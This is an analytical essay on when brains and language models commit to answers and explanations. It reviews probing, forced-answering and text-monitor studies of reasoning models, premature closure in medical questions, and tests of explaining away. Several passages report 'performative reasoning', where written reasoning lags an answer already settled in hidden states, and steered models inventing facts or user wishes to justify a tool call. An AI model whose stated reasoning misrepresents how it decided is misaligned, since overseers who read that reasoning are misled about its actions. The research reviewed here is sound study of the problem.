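People experience something comparable when a meaningless picture suddenly makes sense. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, showed 31 people Mooney images, which are photographs of objects reduced to patches of pure black and white. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button when they recognised the object. They then rated how sudden the solution felt, how certain they were and how pleased they were. The researchers added the three ratings into one measure of insight.

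For each image, the researchers compared brain activity half a second after the picture appeared with activity at the button press. In two of six visual regions, the pattern of activity changed more when the insight was stronger. The patterns also came to match more closely the relations between objects in two artificial networks, one trained on images and the other on text. This suggests that the activity now carried information about the object as well as the patches. The effects were small. The researchers controlled for people solving the high-insight images faster.

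With only two measurements per image, the experiment can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one that ends in the same place. The feeling of suddenness is weak evidence for a jump, because a gradual process could cross a threshold for awareness at one moment.

Magnetic recordings give finer timing. *Object recognition is enabled by an experience-dependent appraisal of visual features* (2020) reports that brain activity first differed between recognised and unrecognised Mooney figures 100 to 120 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when recognised figures produced the same pattern more strongly. The patterns themselves differed only from 210 milliseconds. These are the times at which the differences became detectable, and again either sudden steps or gradual ramps could produce them.

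### Running the test on an artificial network

Many of the obstacles disappear in an artificial network. An experimenter can record every unit, and there is no spiking noise to subtract. Running the same prompt again also reproduces the same internal activity, apart from tiny rounding differences. Repeated runs of one prompt therefore show almost no variance, whatever the network is doing, so the variance test has to use different prompts.

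One way to test for steps is to write a set of clues of about equal strength and present them in many different orders. After six clues, a graded belief should be nearly the same in every run, while a network that switches at different points will give a probability near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others. Clues are never exactly equal, though, and the sigmoid exaggerates the differences between them. If the log-odds are −3 in half the runs and 3 in the other half, the variance of the probabilities is already about 0.20. With many runs, a plot of the log-odds can therefore help show whether they form one broad cluster or two separate ones.

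Luo and colleagues' test of later evidence carries over best to language models. In the rats, it required thousands of trials with clicks at random times. In a language model, the experimenter can find the candidate moment of commitment from the hidden states, then replay the prompt with one extra clue placed before or after that moment. If the cause can't change, a graded belief should move by about the same amount in log-odds wherever the clue is placed, while a committed network should respond only to the earlier clue. Because the experimenter adds the clue, this is also a causal test, which the rat analysis was not.

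The brain's own dynamics have no close counterpart in a transformer. In the rats, activity kept changing between clicks, but a transformer stops after its last layer until another token arrives. Neutral filler words don't create a real pause, because each one is a new input. Treating the layers as moments in time is difficult because each layer has its own weights, so there is no single F to estimate. There are also only a few dozen layers, so even a fairly gradual change may take place between two neighbours. Recurrent networks are more like brains in this respect. With the inhibiting rain and sprinkler units, for instance, one can hold the input fixed and watch the network settle.

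A transformer also keeps the hidden states from all earlier positions and can attend to them again, whereas a rat can't hear the clicks again. A language model that seems to have committed at one word may therefore reweigh the original clues a few words later, so the experimenter should measure the effect of the extra clue at the next position and at several later ones.

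## Finding when a reasoning model settles on an answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning can run to thousands of words, and each word becomes input for the next. An experimenter can therefore look for a commitment at thousands of positions in the text, as well as across a few dozen layers. But the written reasoning can be misleading, because a model may keep comparing options after its answer is settled.

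### Three ways to date an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. All the questions were multiple choice, with options A to D.

The first method is a probe that predicts the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, from the hidden states so far. On R1, an ordinary linear probe on one token predicted the answer 32 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A probe that learned which earlier tokens to use reached 88 percent, averaged over all positions in the text. The answer seems to be readable only at certain tokens, so a probe at the wrong token could easily give too late a date for when the model settled on it.

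Another method, called forced answering, cuts the model's reasoning short. The experimenter deletes everything after a given step, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, then the opening of an answer, and reads the probability the model gives each of the four answer letters.

The last method uses only the text. A second language model, the monitor, reads the reasoning so far and predicts which option the first model will choose. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor. They told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards an option.

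If the probe and the forced answer both give B at step 5, but the monitor can't identify the answer until step 40, the steps in between look like deliberation even though the answer was already available. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

Giving an answer when forced doesn't show that a model has committed to it, because a model with a graded belief will also give the answer it rates most likely, and may change it later. Cutting off the reasoning also puts the model in an unusual situation. In the smaller versions of R1, forced answers were less accurate than the probe, possibly because these models handle interrupted reasoning poorly.

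### Easy questions and hard ones

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall. On these, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. All three methods started with much lower accuracy on the harder questions, which were graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and improved gradually.

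To put a number on the mismatch, the researchers compared how fast the accuracies rise:

mismatch = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose that over the whole text the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.45 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so the mismatch is 0.4. For R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

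These numbers are differences in slope, not shares of answers, so 0.417 does not mean that 42 percent of the reasoning was for show. The mismatch can also be near zero when the text lags behind the hidden states, because parallel curves have the same slope however far apart they are. The monitor's instructions also favoured caution, which probably widened the gap on the easy questions somewhat.

The gradual rise on hard questions is an average over many questions. As with the averaged neurons, the answer to each question could have appeared suddenly, at a different point in each text.

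Individual answers give better evidence of early commitment. On 215 of 522 easy questions, the probe gave R1's final answer a probability of at least 0.9 throughout its reasoning. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 0.9 before R1 had written anything, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

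The rest of the reasoning was also largely unnecessary. The researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence and took the probe's answer. On the easy questions, this kept 97 percent of the original accuracy and used 68 percent fewer tokens. On the hard questions, stopping at 80 percent confidence kept the same share of accuracy and used half the tokens.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In the smallest version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the same MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. So the finding is more about how much a model already knows than about reasoning models in general.

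### Sudden realisations

Reasoning models often write phrases like "Wait" or "I see now". If these phrases appeared just as often when the answer was already fixed, they would only be habit. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where R1 backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered. Such steps made up 2.0% of all steps in the 215 answers with high confidence throughout, compared with 4.5% in the rest. The ratio was similar for GPT-OSS (5.3% compared with 9.6%).

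These moments are about twice as common in answers where the probe's confidence is lower, but many still occur in answers where the probe showed no uncertainty. The counts therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The lower-confidence group also includes every answer that started below 90 percent, whether or not the belief later shifted much.

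Sometimes the text and the probe change together. In one example, R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90 percent. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched answers. This is a good reason not to treat a probe reading of 90 percent as a commitment.

The timing of realisations relative to belief shifts was generally inconsistent. The researchers counted a belief shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percent between two steps, and looked for a realisation within ten steps. On easy questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times. This did not hold on hard questions, GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results changed a lot with the window or threshold. An "aha" in the text is therefore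 weak evidence that a belief shift has just occurred and a poor guide to when it occurred.

### Reasoning written after a decision

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions made before any reasoning about whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained linear probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests.

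They measured the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a tool call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set. The AUROC dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early and late predictions agreed over 80 percent of the time, so reasoning may have changed the decision in up to a fifth of cases.

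The researchers then steered the models along the average difference between the two kinds of case. This flipped 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test set. Steering with similar strength along an unrelated direction flipped none.

The model's reasoning usually supported the decision it was steered towards. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", when its only tool was one that sets the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it decided in its reasoning to set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed on that test set. They agreed on 58 of the cases where steering switched the decision to a tool call, and in 53 of those the steered model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

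This is persuasive evidence that written reasoning can justify a choice that something else caused, but weaker evidence that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. The researchers took the direction from hidden states before the first word, but kept adding it while the model was writing, so it could have affected any later step. The reasoning also seems to have contributed to the decision. The strongest push towards a tool call flipped 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched on and 29 percent with it off. Reasoning should have made little difference if the decision had already been final.

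The early probe scores might also reflect the requests more than the model's decision. If someone asks for a song and the only tool controls the volume, a reader can guess that no tool call will follow. One test set combined requests that no tool fits with simple solvable requests from a separate collection, which could make the two kinds even easier to tell apart.

### A decision that becomes readable only at the end

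Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this problem and got nearly the opposite result. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak. The researchers compared their probes with a classifier given only the conversation's text. They also tested the probes within one kind of situation at a time, so that the probes couldn't succeed by identifying where an example came from.

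| Where the probe read | AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.63 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.98 |

For three quarters of the reasoning, the hidden states revealed hardly more about the decision than the conversation did. The method can detect an early decision, since the probe scored 0.997 at the prompt after Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning.

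The late jump needs some caution too, because the model has often written its conclusion by the end and the probe may just be detecting that text. The test used 196 examples and only four positions within the reasoning, so the decision could have formed at any point in the last quarter. Using full conversations instead of shortened ones also revealed a modest early signal beyond the text.

Mendi and Bent found a problem with cutting the reasoning short as well. Without reasoning, the base model chose to speak almost every time. Cutting the text changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. Compared with filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so its content had a modest influence. Tests that force an answer should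 include a control like this, because otherwise they may show only what the model does when it doesn't reason.

The tool and conversation studies don't strictly contradict each other, because their models and decisions differ. A missing tool is obvious from the request, whereas seeing whether a conversation needs a correction takes some thought. This would match the difference between easy and hard questions in R1. But until someone repeats the tool experiment with the conversation study's controls, the conversation study's finding of a late decision is more trustworthy.

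### How difficulty fools a probe

Many studies probe for whether the answer will be right, which is slightly different from whether the model has settled on it. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. David takes this as a sign that the model assesses its chances of success very early.

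But the model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. A "probe" that knew only which group a problem came from, and nothing about the model's reasoning, would score

(0.726 + 0.820) ÷ 2 = 0.77

where 0.726 is the share of correct answers that came from easy problems and 0.820 is the share of wrong answers that came from hard ones. Most of the 0.84 could therefore come from recognising hard problems. Within the groups the probe scored 0.77 and 0.72, and difficulty varies within each group as well.

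Difficulty also distorts comparisons between earlier and later points in the reasoning. Of the 1,500 problems, only 566 still had reasoning left to probe at 512 tokens, and these were mostly hard. David points out that this change in the sample largely explains the apparent decline in the probe's score over long texts. Plotting when answers become readable therefore requires comparing the same questions at every point.

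Probing a second model can show whether a probe depends on information specific to the first. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes on hidden states at the question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, another model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own, so the information the probes used wasn't private to the model that gave the answer.

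### How leaked text fools a probe

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, shows how an apparently careful test can go wrong. The model, Ouro-RLTT, solved small logic problems and ended each answer with a line beginning "FINAL ANSWER". Kirin first probed everything before that line and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. A later check found that in 56 percent of the answers, the working had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe may have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting one.

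Kirin then applied the probe to only the first 48 tokens, in cases where those tokens stated no answer. The probe scored 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. On a second, harder set of 1,164 problems, the hidden states alone scored 0.683, and a combination of token confidence and simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it needed, scored 0.681. Adding the hidden states to that combination raised the score to 0.734, but the true improvement could be zero.

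The best of Kirin's tests compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74 percent of 73 pairs, so the signal wasn't only difficulty. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens reached 75 percent, so the signal was also visible in the text. It was concentrated in pairs where the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, as we would expect if some of the texts were already moving quickly towards a mistake. On grade-school maths problems, the same comparison gave 53 percent, which is compatible with guessing.

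### Hidden states and the model's own output

A probe can show that a model conceals its answer only if the probe does better than the model's own output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, using 12 models and three tests of knowledge. Their probe chose among the options using the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. In all 36 combinations of model and test, the probe did worse than the best reading of the model's output, by 3.4 to 26 points.

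The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the direction did better in 11 of the 12 models. But a direction calculated from the answers without the questions recovered 96 percent of that accuracy, so the advantage seems to come mostly from the wording of true answers.

Other work finds that probes offer small gains at best over reading the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), controlling for the model's output confidence removed an average of 60 percent of the probe signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06 over information from the output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features of the visible answer matched or outperformed the probes.

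This is compatible with the early answers in R1. On easy questions, forced answering, which reads the model's output, did about as well as the probe from the beginning. So on those questions R1 could already give the answer that the probe found in its hidden states, even though its written working hadn't reached it yet.

How well a probe works also depends on what it is used to predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states added about three points or less to predictions of correctness, but clearly more to predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up. The network itself determines whether it refuses, so it must contain some trace of what leads to the refusal. Correctness also depends on the world, and the network need not represent it. A commitment to an explanation, like a refusal, is determined by the network,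 which gives some reason to hope that a probe can find it.

### Settling on an answer without settling on an explanation

All these methods find when a letter, a yes or no, or the correctness of an answer is settled, which may not be when the model settles on an explanation. In the preeclampsia case, for example, the answer was a symptom and the explanation was a disease. A model could settle on the symptom early because two candidate diseases both cause it, and never choose between the diseases. It could also settle on the disease immediately and then take a long time to choose a symptom.

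Mendi and Bent's study comes closest to separating the two. Each conversation had one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual mistake or an undefined term, that would be the model's reason to speak. A probe identified the kind of gap 51 percent of the time before the reasoning and 34 percent at the end (guessing gives 20, and probes trained on shuffled labels got 29). The decision was easier to read at the end than before the reasoning, so information about the reason was present well before the decision was readable. However, the kind of gap is a property of the conversation, so the model can recognise it just by understanding the input. The probe's early reading also hardly matched the reason the model later stated.

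A more direct test would use patients with two possible diseases that call for the same first treatment. After each step of the model's reasoning, the experimenter would cut off the text and ask one copy of the model for the treatment and another for the disease. If the model gives the same treatment from step 3 onward but keeps changing the disease until step 20, it settled on its answer, the treatment, before its explanation, the disease.

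This test asks the model for the disease, which may cause it to infer one on the spot. The experimenter would therefore also need a probe for the disease, trained on other patients, that could check whether the model represented the disease before the question.

### Premature closure

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before there is enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for it with 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They removed the correct option from half of the 500 questions. The models could abstain if no option was appropriate, and a second version of the prompt encouraged them to abstain when unsure.

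| Model | Still chose an option | With the cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

This is an example of van Fraassen's bad lot, since the models chose the best option from a list that didn't contain the truth. It isn't clear that they believed what they chose. Exam questions nearly always have a right option, so a model may pick the closest one out of habit. The large effect of the prompt suggests that some of the behaviour is a policy about when to answer. Grok 3's large improvement came with lower accuracy on the intact questions. A model's written reasoning could help show whether it believed its answer. If it names the missing diagnosis and then picks another option, it generated the right hypothesis but chose differently because of the question's format.

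Handler and colleagues also used 861 open questions about health, which have no list of options, from a benchmark called HealthBench, with language models as judges. When a question lacked necessary details but sounded harmless, the tested models gave specific advice without asking for more information in 73 to 96 percent of cases. When an incomplete question sounded urgent, they did so in 5 to 36 percent.

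In one of their adversarial cases, a user asked for notes discharging a five-year-old with antibiotics, although the child had fever, sharp pain in the lower right of the abdomen and other classic signs of appendicitis. Some responses named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still included the discharge notes, so the action did not match the explanation. Identifying only when the final decision was made would have revealed nothing about the diagnosis.

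Exam questions also supply all the facts at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models request information about 20 difficult blood cancer cases over three rounds. The models requested an average of 7.5 items in the first round and 1.8 in the last. In that last round, they obtained only about a quarter of the available information. Every model performed worst at weighing alternative diagnoses.

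Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66 percent were still not fully right at the end. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression. Anchoring surely explains some of these cases, but the figure exaggerates the problem. The last round required a much more specific diagnosis, and half of the initially correct diagnoses were not fully right by then either, mostly because they lacked the exact subtype. A model can also give a different wrong diagnosis at the end, which isn't anchoring. Results varied widely between models: Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

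### Effort on abductive problems

If a model works through abductive problems, it should take longer on harder ones, as people do. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compares the time that 120 people spent on 160 short problems with the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote. Each problem gives the beginning and end of a story and two hypotheses about what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

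After Arthur controlled for problem length, the correlation between human time and model tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share between 5 and 30 percent of their variation. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step, and the difference between it and R1 could be due to chance. Averaging over many runs raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55.

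People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People scored 82.5 percent on the problems R1 got right and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong. Arthur argues that this is evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would make few mistakes. That seems right, though some shared errors may come from problems whose official answer is debatable.

The problems supply both hypotheses, so they test how a model chooses between explanations, not how it generates them. Token counts are also a doubtful measure of how long the choice took, because R1 wrote a lot about easy questions after its answer was available. A model might just write more about problems that look confusing. One could test this by forcing an answer after each reasoning step on Arthur's problems, noting when the choice stops changing, and correlating the token counts before and after that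 point with human times. If only the earlier tokens correlated, the effort that models and people share would come from choosing between explanations.

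## Testing whether the inference is explanatory or only associative

A network can settle on "rain" without treating rain as an explanation. Wet lawns and rain often occur together in text, so "the lawn is wet" might activate "rain" only by association, as "salt" activates "pepper". Such a network could pass the first four checks. Only the fifth, that the hypothesis works as an explanation of the observation, can rule out mere association.

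### The case against abduction in language models

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models reproduce the form of human explanations from patterns in text. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then conclude that the battery is the most likely cause. On their account, the model learned to answer this way from many similar answers, including the conversational habit of ending with a verdict. They attribute the abduction to the people who wrote the training text, even though the model's answer looks like listing hypotheses and choosing the best one.

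They add that models nearly always offer an explanation, even when the evidence justifies none. The results on medical exam questions with no correct option are consistent with this claim. They also argue that a system relying on learned patterns may fail when a problem takes an unfamiliar form, a prediction that experiments can test.

Learned associations may be how a network carries out abduction. A doctor also learns from past cases that white spots on the tonsils go with strep throat. The recognition network trained on 1,000 imaginary nights learned everything from how often things occurred together, and it gave the correct posteriors. Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network effectively infers the best explanation when it finds the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. So being statistical can't disqualify a system from abduction. Floridi and colleagues also grant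 that models learn from text that fire causes smoke, but object that this knowledge isn't grounded in experience. Grounding may matter for whether a model understands smoke, but it's less clear why it should matter for inferring rain from a wet lawn.

Their argument covers where a model's knowledge comes from but leaves open how the network uses it. A simple association strengthens "rain" by a fixed amount whenever the lawn is wet, whereas with an explanation the size and even the direction of the change depend on what else is true. A network could in principle memorise the right answer for every familiar combination of facts, so the useful tests involve combinations that can't have appeared in its training data.

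### Predicting what the text withheld

A good hypothesis predicts things that nobody has observed yet. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a hidden grid in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They gave Gemma-2-27B up to 2,048 tokens of common words, generated by a process that moved between neighbouring squares of a four-by-four grid. Each square had four words, and at each step the process emitted one of the current square's words. The list looked random, and the model received no description of the grid.

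The grid allows only 768 different steps between words, and a text of this length would normally contain about nine in ten of them. The researchers therefore kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring squares out of the text, then presented them at the end. Suppose "river" and "dog" belong to neighbouring squares, but "dog" never followed "river" in the text. Copying whatever followed "river" earlier would not favour "dog". On these withheld steps, Gemma still scored words from neighbouring squares above other words. Its preference was 2.2 standard deviations stronger than near the start of the text, though 0.78 weaker than on ordinary steps late in the text.

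The four words on each square came from one category, such as animals or food, which weakens this result as evidence that the model inferred a grid. If "cat" had followed "lake", a model that treats similar words as interchangeable would expect "dog" after "river" without having inferred any grid. Such a model would be doing more than copying word pairs, but it would rely heavily on similarities learned in training. Putting four unrelated words on each square would be a better test, because the model could then group words only by the neighbours they share.

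Hosseini and colleagues also measured how sharply the path of the hidden states turned from word to word. In the middle layers, the path became straighter as the text grew, including on withheld steps. But they did not intervene on the path's straightness. In a set of riddles, which are closer to everyday abduction, the path through the answer became less straight after eight examples, so a straight path is not a general sign that a model has found an explanation.

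### When inference succeeds and when it fails

If a network infers a hidden cause on some attempts and not on others, its hidden states should differ between the two kinds of attempt. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) looked for this difference with a simple game. Each round shows one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and the player answers "left" or "right". Two hidden rules determine the correct answers, and the second reverses every answer of the first. The rule switches without warning every 15 to 32 rounds.

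After a switch, a player who learns each word separately will get all four words wrong once, while a player who explains the first error by a change of rule can reverse the other three answers immediately. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. A session passed if its answers to these words, across all its switches, were right significantly more often than chance.

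Eleven open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, passed in 16.2 percent of valid sessions, and larger models passed more often. People passed more often still, but the study excluded 17 of its 58 participants because their overall accuracy was below 80 percent. Someone who relearned every word after each switch would score about 83 percent at best, so this rule probably removed some people who would have failed.

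The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish the two rules using the model's hidden states for some of the words, then tested it on the other words. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the decoder read | Failed sessions | Passed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, on words it was not trained on | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The same, higher layers only | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Which word was shown | 0.99 | 0.99 |

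In successful sessions, the network's representation of the rule depended less on the current word. The network would need such a representation to apply what it learned from "baf" to the other words. Even in failed sessions, a decoder could read the rule with about 0.90 accuracy before each new word appeared. Those models often had the right hypothesis available in some form but didn't apply it to the next word.

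Model size may explain part of the difference, since larger models had both clearer representations of the rule and more passes. The dividing line is also rough, since a session with 12 switches passed with 10 correct answers but failed with 9. More seriously, the words were new only in the sense that they had not appeared since the last switch. After the first two blocks, the text contained examples of both rules, so a model could match the latest answers to an earlier stretch and copy from it. Withholding one word under the second rule until late in the game would prevent this.

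Zeng and Wang then trained the models on other games of the same kind, which raised the pass rate to 76.1 percent. A second training method adjusted the models' hidden states so that the shift from one rule to the other pointed in the same direction across different conditions. This method did not train the models to predict answers, and it raised the pass rate to 43.2 percent. It added 21 percentage points to accuracy on the critical answer when applied to the higher layers, but only 5 when applied to the lowest.

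This is decent evidence that a shared representation of the rule helps a network infer it. But the second method needed labels for the active rule, so the training supplied information about the hidden cause. Its results show what can support inference, and are weaker evidence about what the unaltered models do.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

A wet lawn is associated with both rain and sprinklers, so a network that relied only on association would activate both. An explanation doesn't need to include both if one is enough to account for the wet lawn. In the wet-grass example, rain alone has a posterior probability of 0.64, while rain and the sprinkler together have only 0.07.

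Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models prefer economical explanations. They wrote puzzles about invented categories, such as "wumpus", arranged in a tree like a family of animal species. Some facts are missing, and the model has to propose facts that would explain a set of observations. The benchmark records whether the proposals explain everything, whether they match the simplest explanation exactly, and how economical they are:

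quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis ÷ average uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proof of an observation. In an example with real animals, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses, including "all rodents are mammals", and each has three uses. A less economical answer also explains every observation, but it has separate hypotheses for rats and squirrels, and it adds "all cats are hairy" although "all mammals are hairy" already covers cats. Its five hypotheses have ten uses in total, an average of 2. Dividing this by the simplest explanation's average of 3 gives a quality of 0.67.

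The models in the main tests were more than 80 percent accurate when one fact was missing and there was a single level of categories. When several facts were missing, adding a second level of categories reduced accuracy from above 80 percent to below 50 percent for all but one model, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older Llama model. In the simpler worlds, their hypotheses often explained the observations almost perfectly but matched the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

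Some models repeated an observation as the hypothesis meant to explain it. Worked examples helped somewhat with deep trees if they were equally deep, but simple examples made little difference. This fits Floridi and colleagues' prediction that performance depends on familiar forms.

A network's failure to find the simplest explanation is weak evidence that it isn't performing abduction, because Ray and Garcez's definition allows explanations to include unnecessary hypotheses, and the best combination of hypotheses can be hard to find.

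### From effect to cause

Explanation has a direction that association lacks. Rain explains the wet lawn but the wet lawn doesn't explain the rain, even though the words "rain" and "lawn" can each bring up the other. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* by reversing rules while keeping the same words.

In one problem, everything that was in the bag is white, and these balls are white. The best hypothesis is that the balls were in the bag. In the reversed version, all white things were in the bag. The balls must then have been in the bag, but this doesn't explain their colour, so the correct answer is "Neither is a good explanation". That answer was correct for half of the 216 problems.

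Without examples, GPT-4 correctly answered 80 percent of the problems where a positive hypothesis was correct, 93 percent of those where a negative one was, and none of the "neither" problems. With eight worked examples, Llama-3-70B got 63 percent of the "neither" problems right, while GPT-4 got 3 percent. Models were also generally less accurate when the rule contradicted common sense, as people are in similar tests of deduction.

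This result could reflect the wording of the prompt rather than association without direction. The prompt asked for the most plausible hypothesis, and in the reversed problems the hypothesis marked wrong is certain to be true, so a model could reasonably choose it as a conclusion without regarding it as an explanation. Some models also avoided "neither" in the matching deduction test, where GPT-3.5 chose it correctly only 2 percent of the time. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Sun and Saparov found reversed hypotheses in their own tests, such as "all mammals are cats" in place of "all cats are mammals", but their results don't establish how often the newest models make this mistake.

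A better test of direction would avoid asking for an explanation at all. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a property called screening off. If rain affects your shoes only by wetting the lawn you walk across, then once you know that the lawn is wet, your wet shoes give no further information about rain. We can compare this clue with two others:

| Added to "the lawn is wet" | Correct probability of rain |
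|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 |
| The street beyond the fence is wet | 1 |
| Someone's shoes got wet crossing the lawn | 0.71 |
| The sprinkler ran | 0.20 |

All three clues involve water, so a network that relied on association would probably raise "rain" for each of them. A network that represented the direction of the causes would raise it for the first clue, leave it unchanged for the second, and lower it for the third.

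### Confirming a rival cause

The last row of that table is explaining away, which is probably the most useful of these tests because the correct change runs against the usual association. It doesn't happen with every pair of causes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure* gives the condition: one cause must make less difference to the effect when the other is present. For rain, the relevant ratio is

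P(wet | rain) ÷ P(wet | no rain)

This is 1 if the sprinkler ran. If it didn't, only rain could have wet the lawn, and the ratio is infinite.

Now suppose a fuse always blows if the kettle and the heater are both on, blows one time in ten if only one is on, and one time in twenty if neither is. The kettle doubles the risk when the heater is off, but multiplies it by ten when the heater is on. If the kettle is on with probability 0.2 and the heater with probability 0.1, independently, there is a 46 percent chance that the kettle was on when the fuse blew. Learning that the heater was also on raises this to 71 percent. A network that had only learned to lower the probability of one cause whenever another is confirmed would get this case wrong.

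Tests of explaining away in language models have mostly relied on the models' answers. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) includes questions that state the causal links and the probabilities, so these questions largely test calculation. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away of four models, Claude 3 showed some, and Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 showed none. The paper suggests that the last two may have been reasoning by association.

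Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models and 48 undergraduates. Each problem describes two independent causes of one effect and asks for a probability from 0 to 100. The strength of explaining away is

P(cause 1 | effect, no cause 2) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2)

For the wet grass this is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The students averaged about 0.1, and most models were well above that. Most models also kept the two causes independent when the problem included no information about the effect, which people often fail to do.

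In one version, the researchers replaced the names of the causes and the effect with random ten-character strings. No training text could have linked those strings, so ordinary word association can't account for explaining away here. Most models still explained away more strongly than people had in the original version. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in nearly the same pattern whatever the researchers changed.

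This is the best evidence here against the view that models only associate familiar causes with familiar effects. The models could still be applying a learned template for problems with two causes, especially as the prompts state that each cause can produce the effect independently. But applying such a template correctly to unfamiliar causes is much of what explanatory inference requires. The fuse problem would test whether a model can also tell when the template doesn't apply.

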